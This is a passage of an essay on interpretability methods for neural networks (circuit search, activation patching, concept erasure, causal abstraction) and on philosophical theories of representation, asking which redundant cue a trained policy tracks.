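Mueller argues that missing a few components to keep the search manageable could matter, because some kinds of information may be more redundant than others, and the search would then miss those kinds in particular. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

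With an OR, patching one component can leave the output unchanged even though the relevant information is encoded both there and elsewhere. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the information was encoded elsewhere, so readers could wrongly conclude that the patched component doesn't encode it.

### OR gates in circuit searches

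Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, studied how redundancy affects automated searches for circuits, which are small sets of connections that perform a task. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output when the experimenter corrupts everything else. It is complete if removing it from the model destroys performance. When either of two connections is enough (an OR), a faithful circuit needs only one, but a complete circuit needs both. Researchers also want circuits to be small, which favors leaving out the other connection when they search for faithful circuits.

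To test this, Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that each contribute 1 to a total, s. For AND, the network outputs ReLU(s − 1), and for OR, 1 − ReLU(1 − s). They then ran three search methods on the OR network:

- ACDC removes connections one at a time and leaves out any whose removal makes little difference. It dropped whichever head it tested first and kept the other.
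- EAP estimates each connection's effect from a gradient, with all other connections intact. It found neither head.
- EdgePruning learns which connections to keep while limiting their number. It kept one head, and its starting values determined which.

When the researchers restored connections in a damaged run instead, all three methods found both heads. They then had the same trouble with AND.

The researchers therefore combined the two tests. They labelled a connection AND if only removal detected it, OR if only restoration detected it, and ADDER (a sum) if both did. They checked these labels in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two AND connections into the same component did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing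 one.

The combined method also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the names task, searches by removal alone produced more disagreements than the combined method did. The average difference was about 510 connections for EdgePruning, 127 for ACDC and 15 for EAP. This fits the results from the small transformer, where EdgePruning and ACDC chose arbitrarily between the heads and EAP chose neither. So two research groups could report different but faithful circuits for the same network.

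In GPT-2 small, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, so they probably combine several pathways for one cue. To find an OR between two cues, researchers would need a different damaged run, in which the altered prompt changes both cues. If it changes only X, an OR policy still responds to Y, so its output doesn't change and there is nothing to restore. After finding the pathways, researchers could use prompts that change one cue at a time to see which cue each pathway carries.

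The labels also depend on the cut-offs for keeping connections. If the search by removal keeps many more connections than the search by restoration, the method mislabels some sums as AND, so Chen and colleagues made the two circuits equal in size. A unit that follows the majority of three pathways fits none of the labels, because changing a single pathway doesn't affect it in either run.

### The cost of testing every combination

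Testing every combination of pathways would reveal all these patterns, but the number of tests grows too fast. Twenty pathways have 190 pairs and 1,048,576 subsets. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Testing all pairs is feasible, but it detects only twofold redundancy, because if any one of three pathways is enough, removing two still changes nothing.

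A search needs far fewer tests if removing more pathways never restores a lost output. We can go through the 20 pathways once, removing each one and putting it back only if the output is lost. This leaves a set in which every pathway is needed. We then remove that set and search the other pathways in the same way. If either of two pathways is enough to produce the output, this finds both in about 40 tests. Researchers found GPT-2 small's backup heads in a similar way.

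Finding a sufficient set of pathways, removing it and searching again fails when the sufficient sets overlap. Suppose any two of pathways A, B and C are enough to produce the behavior, and the first search drops A and keeps B and C. Once we remove B and C, A isn't enough by itself, so the search ends without showing that A mattered.

The assumption behind the strategy can also fail. Heimersheim and Nanda note that some attention heads consistently make performance worse, so removing them improves it. A circuit that leaves out such harmful components can seem to account for all of a model's performance even if it contains only half of the helpful ones.

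### Activity that the network never produces

Ablation can put a network into a state that no input produces. Mueller cites an example from Nanda in which the activity of two neurons always lies on a circle. Replacing both with their averages puts them at the centre of the circle, a combination that never occurs naturally.

Patching reduces this problem by using activity from a real run, but the problem remains for redundant pathways. If A and B agreed on every training input, patching only A makes them disagree, however realistic A's new activity is. Training never tested the network's response to that disagreement. Patching both pathways from the same altered prompt keeps them in agreement. Joint removal can therefore be a more natural test than removing either pathway alone.

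### Switching on a dormant pathway

A patch can also produce the expected change through units that the network wasn't using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a small network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with x but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

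Researchers often patch a direction, a weighted combination of units, because networks can spread a feature over many units. Suppose x is 1, and we patch in activity from a run where x was 5, along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used the variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to switch on the second, which is normally dormant. The network never does this by itself, but the result can make it seem that we have found where the network stores x.

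Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction so that patching it changes the model's output as intended. In one MLP layer, they found a direction that seemed to carry the position of the names. Patching it reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names by 46.7%, even though patching the whole layer increased the gap by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. It should have changed little if the rest of the direction had carried the signal.

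The method can also succeed. In the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, it found a direction that reduced the gap by 140.7%, so the wrong name scored higher than the right one on average. After a similar removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, object to calling these results an "interpretability illusion". They regard them as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. They also applied the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the true carrier of the signal. Patching that unit gives an output of 5, but patching only the part of its direction that affects the output gives 1.8, so the test seems to reject the correct answer.

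That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale that part to length 1, patching it gives 5 again. But the same happens with the dormant combination, because the small network's output depends on only one direction. So we can't use the small network to find out whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2 small. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size is significant for one component, because three such components together would change the answer.

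Counting successful patches could overstate the number of pathways that carry a cue, whichever side is right about the word "illusion". Before calling a pathway redundant, researchers should check that, in ordinary runs, its activity varies with the cue in directions that affect the output. A dormant pathway is also different from a backup, because its activity comes from the patch.

### Erasing a cue from a whole layer

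Researchers can try to erase a cue from a layer, which should remove all the copies there at once, instead of looking for each pathway. Amnesic probing trains a linear probe to predict the cue, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this until linear probes fail. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates the smallest change that removes all linear correlation between the layer's activity and the cue.

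Linear erasure can leave behind information about a cue. Suppose that a cue c is 1 or −1, r is a random sign, and two units hold r and r × c. No weighted sum of the units correlates with c, so linear erasure changes neither unit. But their product is exactly c, and a later layer could learn to compute it.

Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma argued in 2022 that using probes to erase a concept can leave part of it behind and can also destroy features that the task needs.

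Both problems are severe for cues that always agree. Let two units hold X and Y, each 1 or −1, and suppose that we fit the eraser for X on training data. Since X and Y are indistinguishable there, the smallest sufficient change subtracts their average from both units:

(X, Y) → ((X − Y)/2, (Y − X)/2).

In every training state, both units become 0, so the method erases Y along with X. In the conflicting state (1, −1), the average is 0 and the units keep their values, so the method erases nothing. If erasing both cues lowers performance, the network used at least one of them, but we can't tell which. Fitting the eraser on data in which the cues vary independently solves this, because the eraser then removes only the unit that holds X.

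Mueller considers it unclear how redundancy affects erasure methods in general. A change to one layer could miss information that reaches the output by another route, unless everything relevant passes through that layer.

### Many circuits in one network

Even an exhaustive search may not produce a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They could interpret each circuit's units as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

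They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that behaved like each algorithm's variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

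These numbers don't measure how redundant the cues are. XOR depends on both inputs in every state, so neither input is redundant, and each of the 85 circuits must use both. Many of the circuits may differ only in connections that don't affect the output on the tested inputs.

We can make the opposite mistake with an OR policy. A circuit that reads only X gives the right action in every training state, and so does a circuit that reads only Y, so finding one of them doesn't show that the policy ignores the other cue. Having two explanations matters here because the circuits predict different actions when the cues conflict, though Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several may not matter if each one lets us predict and control the network.

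### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It requires a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, such that intervening on a variable and intervening on the corresponding activity have matching effects. Researchers usually test this by replacing some of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another, then counting how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

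Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, this requirement rules nothing out. Any network can then match any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions such as that different inputs produce different internal activity. In their experiments, sufficiently flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on the names task in untrained language models with random weights. But the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed, so a map's complexity is still evidence about what a network has learned.

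In the formal version of this result, the network and the algorithm must give the same outputs on the inputs considered. If those inputs are all training states, every policy in the four-policy table qualifies. An unrestricted map could then match one network to an algorithm that reads X, to one that reads Y, and to one that computes OR. Including states where the cues conflict rules out any algorithm whose action differs from the network's in those states, but it can't separate the X-first, Y-first and averaging networks, which have the same output in every state.

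Sutter and colleagues note that restricting the map to linear functions prevents the trivial result, but this restriction doesn't determine which cue comes first. We saw that a layer of the X-first network that holds X, Y and H can also be described with X, Y and K, where K = X + H − Y, and this change of variables is linear. If we swap K between inputs and convert back to X, Y and H, the output always matches the Y-first algorithm's prediction. Both algorithms therefore pass the test perfectly in the same layer. The only remaining reason to prefer the X-first description is the earlier one, that a ReLU unit can't be negative.

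## Is there a fact about which variable is tracked?

The X-first and Y-first networks both output the larger of two cues, so their outputs match for every pair of inputs. They track the same cue if tracking depends only on how the action varies with the inputs. But if it depends on how the network produces the action, they may track different cues, because at (1,1) X drives the output directly in one network and Y does in the other.

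### Same function, different networks

On a behavioural account, what a policy tracks depends only on its action in each possible state. This is enough to separate the four policies that fit the training, because they act differently when the cues conflict. But the account leaves out whether a policy used a cue on a particular occasion. Of the two programs for the OR policy, one reads both cues and the other reads X first and stops if it is 1. A behaviourist has to conclude that the two programs track the same thing even at (1,1), where the second never reads Y.

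A behaviourist also has to ignore whether a model computes an action or looks it up in a table of every possible input, because on the behavioural account the algorithm can't affect what the model tracks. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models sometimes act on internal representations rather than by memorised look-up, and treats this as a question about which algorithm a model runs.

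If the internal mechanism instead determines which cue a policy tracks, two policies can track different cues even though they would never act differently. Further training can reveal this difference. The X-first network computes aX + b·ReLU(Y − X), and the Y-first network computes aY + b·ReLU(X − Y), with a and b both starting at 1. Gradient descent then adjusts a and b in each network, training only on the state (1,0) with 0 as the correct output.

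In the X-first network, the hidden unit is off at (1,0), so only a changes, falling to 0. In the Y-first network, Y is 0, so only b changes, falling to 0. The table shows the resulting outputs.

| Network after retraining | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y-first | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Y-first network has become the Y policy. The X-first network now gives the wrong output when both cues are present, because it relied on X in that case. So the mechanism matters to anyone who plans to correct a policy later. A behaviourist could count responses to further training as behaviour, but then what a policy tracks would no longer depend only on its actions in each state.

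Relying on the mechanism is a problem because one network can fit several descriptions. We saw that the X-first layer also fits the Y-first algorithm after a linear change of variables, and that a tiny XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits. Someone who relies on the mechanism can reply that training adjusts particular weights, so we have a reason to prefer the variables those weights multiply. In the example above, a multiplies X, and the retrained network fails in the way the X-first description predicts. This reply is weaker for large networks, where a single weight rarely multiplies anything as simple as a cue.

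Comparing the internal activity of two networks also requires care, because models with different architectures can have activity with a similar geometry without being sensitive to the same property of the input (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Could the policy track "X or Y"?

Perhaps we don't have to choose between the cues. The OR policy outputs 1 exactly when at least one cue is 1, so we could say that it tracks the single variable "X or Y". Changing the value of this variable changes the action in all four states, which isn't true of X alone or Y alone.

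But we can do the same for any policy by defining the variable as whatever makes the policy act. Then the policy can never be mistaken about it. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor raised it against the simplest causal theory of meaning, which holds that a mental representation stands for whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Since the paper caused the person's "cat" representation, the theory implies that this representation means "cat or crumpled paper", so the person made no mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with this problem.

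The "Coin" feature in one CoinRun network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. If we say that the feature tracks "coin or curved yellow-brown shape", we can no longer call that response an error.

We could avoid this by allowing only cues that accompanied reward in training. "X or Y" would then exclude the curved shape, and the policy could be wrong when neither cue was present. But Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a reason to look for something simpler than a list. If a frog's ancestors survived by catching three species of fly, the signal that guides its tongue probably doesn't represent "species 1 or species 2 or species 3". Lists like this are generally poor explanations, and "fly" explains the frog's success better.

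The property that unifies two signs at a fork might be their common source, the correct direction. That source also explains why following either sign earned a reward. But the policy has access to the correct direction only through the signs, and its action depends on that direction whichever sign it follows. Philosophers have argued for decades, usually with a frog as the example, about whether an internal state can represent something that the system can't detect directly.

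### Flies or small dark moving things?

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its natural habitat, most such things are flies or other food. Does the signal in its brain represent flies, food, or small dark moving things? The answer determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet has made an error if the signal represents food, but if it represents small dark moving things, the frog identified the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it wasn't food.

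Fred Dretske bases his answer on indication. A state indicates a condition if, in the right circumstances, it occurs only when the condition holds. A state represents a condition if its function is to indicate that condition, and it has this function because evolution or learning recruited it because it indicated the condition. Since a state can fail to perform its function, it can misrepresent.

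Dretske discussed ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. The magnets have misled them if the magnets' function is to indicate a lack of oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske found both descriptions of the function plausible, and he saw this as a problem.

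To get a determinate answer, Dretske at first required that the creature be able to keep learning new cues for the same distant condition, so that its state could not represent any fixed list of nearer cues. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which completes the list. The objection applies to a trained policy as soon as training ends, because its weights stop changing and its list of cues is complete.

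Ruth Millikan looks instead at what uses the signal. The frog's prey-catching system did its job in the past only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the signal represents food. Karen Neander looks at what produces the signal. Evolution can have selected the frog's visual system only for responding to things it is able to respond to. These include a small, dark, moving shape but not nutritional value, so the signal represents the shape.

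Shea combines the two sides by requiring the content both to correlate with the signal and to explain directly how the behaviour succeeded. Being small and dark doesn't feed a frog, which rules out Neander's answer. Flies do feed it, and the signal correlates with them, so Shea concludes that the signal represents something like a fly at a particular place. Shea doesn't think the theory can determine whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object", and considers this acceptable in such a simple system.

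CoinRun fits this dispute closely. The coin corresponds to the food, and the right-hand end of the level corresponds to the small dark moving thing. The agent earned its reward by touching the coin, but it seems to have found its way mostly by heading right. On an approach like Millikan's, the state that sends the agent right means something like "the coin is this way", so an agent that runs past a moved coin is mistaken about where the coin is. On an approach like Neander's, the same state represents the direction or the end of the level, so the agent has made no mistake. People may therefore agree about everything such an agent does and still disagree about whether it misperceives its target or correctly perceives a proxy.

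Which description is more useful depends on what we want to explain. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus that like the sight of red and climb hills to see it. This keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valleys, and is the only reason the liking spread. Pietroski argued that the kimus' inner state represents red, and that a test could support this. If we plant a red flag in a crowd of snorfs, the kimus will eagerly join them. "Red" predicts the result of this contrary substitution, while "no snorfs" doesn't. Millikan and Shea nevertheless hold that the state represents the absence of snorfs. Shea argues that contents tied to what an organism can discriminate explain failure poorly, such as why a toad does badly in a place full of small dark things that aren't flies. Neander's kind of answer, which uses such contents, is more helpful for predicting what a policy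 will do when its cues conflict.

### Does it help to ask what training selected for?

Fodor doubted that selection could choose between features that always occur together. If flies and small dark moving things coincided perfectly, a frog benefited equally from snapping at either. The standard reply is that selection is a causal process. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so evolution selected hearts for pumping. Similarly, the reward in CoinRun was caused by touching the coin, not by reaching the wall.

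This reply identifies what the designers rewarded, which may not be what the network learned. Suppose two designers each train a policy at the fork, one rewarding it for going where sign X points and the other for going where sign Y points. The signs always agree, and both training runs start from the same random seed, so the rewards are the same, and therefore so are the weight updates and the final networks. If content depends on what made the behaviour successful, one network represents sign X and the other sign Y, even though the networks are identical.

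Supporters of historical theories already accept results like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their theories imply that Swampman, a duplicate of a person that forms by chance, has no thoughts about anything, because nothing selected its brain states for any function. But knowing which sign each of the two networks is supposed to represent does not help predict its behaviour, because both will do the same thing when the signs disagree.

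Neander's version avoids this result, because the identical networks respond to the same signs. It also separates the X policy from the Y policy, since training can't have selected a response to Y in a network that never responds to Y. But to apply it, we first have to know which cues the network responds to, and that is what we wanted to use the theory to find out.

With an OR policy, the training history can be overdetermined too, so appealing to it raises the same question again. Suppose the network already responds to both cues at some point in training, and either response is enough to earn the reward. At (1,1), the response to Y then makes no difference to the reward, because the response to X would have earned it anyway. Whether the response to Y helped cause the reward depends on one's theory of overdetermination. In a review of Neander's 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, Martinez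 makes the general point that Neander's theory gets its determinacy from causation, so contents can't be more determinate than causes are.

Gradient descent makes this less of a problem in the two-weight model. Both weights grew because each cue helped reduce an error that the other hadn't yet removed, so training selected both responses. That answer seems right, but we could have read it from the final weights.

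Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories which ground content in an agent's evolution or learning history face a persistent tension between giving determinate contents and allowing for error. If we look forward instead, what a policy tracks might depend on how later training would correct it. The retraining example shows that the effect of later training can differ between networks with the same function. But what the policy tracks would then also depend on which corrections the trainers would make, and if the cues went on agreeing, there would be nothing to correct.

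### Where redundancy strains the test for representation

Several recent philosophers have turned theories of representation into tests for neural networks. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for whether a pattern of internal activity represents a property:

- **Information.** The activity carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform its task.
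- **Misrepresentation.** The activity could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

A property meets the information criterion if a probe can predict it from the network's activity. When X and Y always agree, any probe that predicts X predicts Y equally well, so both cues meet the criterion even if the network discarded one. This is a good reason to require more than information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) likewise holds that a system can share a lot of information with a variable without having any state that represents it.

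To test for use, Harding would reduce the information about one property while leaving the rest of the activity's information unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. This intervention has to meet two conditions:

1. Every successful probe for X becomes less certain, provided it is a plausible model of how the network reads the information.
2. Every such probe for another property, including Y, keeps roughly the same predictions.

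If X and Y always agree, the successful probes for X are the same as the successful probes for Y. No intervention can then meet both conditions, because it would have to make the same probes less certain and also leave them unchanged. Harding foresees that correlated properties may cause this difficulty, and suggests that in some cases it is "genuinely indeterminate" which property the activity represents. But Harding also mentions the remedy of experimenting on inputs where the properties differ.

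Even then, an OR policy can fail the test for use. Suppose one unit holds X, another holds Y, and the output is the larger of the two. At (1,1), we can remove the information in the X unit by setting it to ½. The output stays at 1 because the Y unit is still at 1, and the same happens if we set the Y unit to ½ instead. Neither cue seems to be in use, although the policy uses nothing else. Harding notes that backup mechanisms can "wash out" an intervention like this, and suggests measuring its effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. That would help if a backup took over several layers later, but it doesn't help here, because the next step combines the two units.

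At (1,0), setting the X unit to ½ lowers the output from 1 to ½. Whether this makes the output worse depends on what the right output was. If the designers meant the policy to follow X, the right output was 1, so the output got worse and X passes the test. If they meant it to follow Y, the right output was 0, so the output improved and X fails, even though the network is the same.

The misrepresentation criterion also depends on which variable we take as the target. In Harding's version, activity misrepresents a property if correcting it would improve the output. If Y is the target, we can treat the X unit as a sign of Y, which it reliably was in training. At (1,0) the unit is at 1 although Y is 0, and correcting it to 0 would give the right output, so it misrepresents Y. If X is the target, the unit represents X correctly, so we face the same dispute as in the frog case.

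So redundancy causes the most trouble for the use criterion, which can fail at (1,1) even when we know everything about the network. The information criterion is too easy to meet, and we can apply the misrepresentation criterion once the designers decide what the policy should do when the cues conflict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three criteria to a network that judges whether items match, such as the expressions on two faces. If the network treats two different faces as the same, this misrepresentation can help explain its wrong answer. The explanation works because the task specifies a right answer for every input, whereas training with agreeing cues doesn't specify one for inputs where the cues conflict.

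Yetman's conditions handle the OR policy better. Under them, an internal state represents a feature if it carries exploitable information about the feature, exploiting that information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Removing the state doesn't have to make the output worse, so the X unit and the Y unit can both qualify. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed either. Yetman points out that someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map.

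These conditions are weaker than Harding's, and Yetman deliberately makes "enables" undemanding, so that even wearing glasses enables someone to navigate. The conditions are well suited to identifying which cues a policy can act on, but they don't establish which cue produced the action at (1,1), because a backup that plays no role in that state could still meet them through its role in other states.

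### How much does it track each cue?

The question "which cue?" may be too crude. In the two-weight model, the cues contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the score. In the squared version, the weaker cue's share falls smoothly from 20% to 0.07% as the starting values shrink. Any point we chose as the one where the model stops tracking that cue would be arbitrary, and we don't need to choose one if tracking comes in degrees.

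But the degrees depend on what we measure. The weaker cue's Shapley share is 0.2 of the score but half of the action. When the two cues point in opposite directions, the policy always follows the stronger one, so by that measure the weaker cue has no influence. A defender can reply that these are degrees of different things, just as a car can have a high top speed and slow acceleration. Each number is a fact about the policy, but a defender who replies this way gives up the idea of a single quantity called "the degree to which the policy tracks X".

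Degrees of tracking are also different from degrees of evidence or correlation. Harding treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what we want to explain. That evidence can be weak even if the policy relies wholly on one cue. In Shea's theory, a stronger correlation doesn't automatically take priority over a weaker one in determining content. The frog's signal may correlate more closely with small dark things than with flies and still represent flies.

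### X rather than what?

When both signs at the fork read "left", whether the signpost policy goes left because X reads "left" depends on what we compare "left" with. Reversing X, which compares "left" with "right", suggests that it does. Blanking X, which compares "left" with a blank sign, suggests that it doesn't. These results don't conflict, because they involve different comparisons.

Some philosophers think that causal claims in general contain such comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes theories that contrast the effect, the cause, or both with an alternative. Schaffer's 2005 theory contrasts both, and Weber and De Bal quote its thesis that causation has the form "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*". They conclude that this way of thinking helps in law, genetics and physics, though the benefit differs by field.

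For the signpost policy, we can then say:

- X's reading "left" rather than "right" caused the policy to go left rather than right.
- X's reading "left" rather than being blank didn't cause it to go left rather than do anything else.
- Both signs' reading "left" rather than being blank caused it to go left rather than stand still.

All three statements can be true together, and none of them requires us to look inside the network.

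A 2015 talk, also titled *Contrastive Causation*, argues that contrasts solve most of the puzzles only if we have an account of which contrasts are admissible. It argues that the context of a causal claim determines this, and that the contrasts are redundant once we take the context into account. The objection may be right about everyday conversation, but stating the contrast is useful in an experiment even if the context could in principle supply it. The researcher chooses whether to blank a sign or reverse it, and another researcher can't repeat the test without knowing which.

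Others hold that causation relates just two events, and that whether one caused the other doesn't depend on what we compare them with. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* offers a possible compromise by separating a concept of causation that doesn't depend on our interests from one that reflects what we find relevant. Contrasts might belong only to the second concept. X and Y could then each contribute to an action whatever we compared them with, and the contrast would determine only which contribution is worth mentioning.

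Contrasts don't solve every case. At (1,1) in the OR policy, each cue's only alternative value is 0, so the only true contrastive claim is still about the pair.

Contrasts between inputs also fail to separate the X-first and Y-first networks. To separate them, we also have to say which variables we are considering, as in James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation. In this theory, X is a direct cause of the output, relative to a set of variables, if changing X would change the output while we hold all the others in the set at some fixed values. If the set contains only the cues and the output, X and Y are both direct causes of the output in both networks. If it also contains the hidden unit, X is a direct cause in the X-first network while Y acts only through the hidden unit, and the reverse holds in the Y-first network. These claims describe how each network works in general, so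 they don't settle what caused the output at (1,1). But they show that whether the networks track the same variable can depend on which set of variables we consider.

Hitchcock (2003) supports this way of thinking in *Of humean bondage*. He doubts that any one relation deserves to be called "the" causal relation, and argues that philosophers should describe the many ways in which events can be connected. His doubt is about whether the causal relation is unique, not whether it is objective. A policy can likewise have many objective relations to its cues without any one of them being "the" tracking relation.

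### When there seems to be no answer

A sceptic could conclude that nothing determines which cue a policy tracks. Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, holds that no available scientific theory of content picks out contents as fine-grained and determinate as we usually assume. Daniel Dennett and David Papineau accept that there may be no determinate answer for an animal as simple as a frog, and the networks in our examples are simpler than a frog.

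Scepticism about every case goes too far, because the X policy and the Y policy behave differently when the cues conflict. A more cautious sceptic could say that "it tracks X" is just a useful way of talking. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that this kind of position tends to collapse into one of its rivals when questioned. Here we can ask why the description is useful. If it is useful because it predicts what the policy does when the cues conflict, some fact makes it useful, and we can investigate that fact. If it predicts and explains nothing, we can drop it.

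Sometimes there seems to be no fact about which variable a policy tracks only because the available tests can't find it. If cues X and Y always agree in training and testing, we can't tell which one the policy follows, but it may already be true that it would follow X if they disagreed. The contradiction between Harding's two conditions is a limit of testing in this sense when someone can create inputs in which the cues conflict. We may never get a clean test for shape and texture, because every intervention on them also changes something else.

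In other cases, more experiments won't help because we have all the evidence but have asked an incomplete question. For example, we know exactly how the signpost policy acts in every state, but "does X matter when both signs read left?" has no single answer until we say whether we would blank X or reverse it. We can tell that a question is incomplete when adding a contrast or a list of variables makes conflicting answers compatible.

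A question can also rest on a false assumption. "Which one of the cues produced the output at (1,1)?" has no correct answer for the averaging network because it assumes that one cue produced the whole output, when each cue supplied half.

Which variable a policy tracks is indeterminate only if several answers remain after we have fixed the contrast and the variables and run every relevant test. Shea describes a possible example in the brain, where one signal might represent either that most of the dots on a screen are red or that the screen's overall colour is mostly red. A second signal, which represents what will earn a reward, has the same ambiguity. Either reading explains the choices if we apply it to both signals, but mixing the two explains them badly, so the facts still rule out some answers.

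The X-first layer has the same structure if we ignore that its hidden unit can't be negative. We can describe its output as X + H, where H = ReLU(Y − X), or as Y + K, where K = ReLU(X − Y). But we can't describe it as X + K, which would give 2 at (1,0), where the network outputs 1. If the wiring of a larger network favoured neither of the first two descriptions, there would be no fact about which cue came first, though there would still be a fact about which internal variable has to go with each cue.
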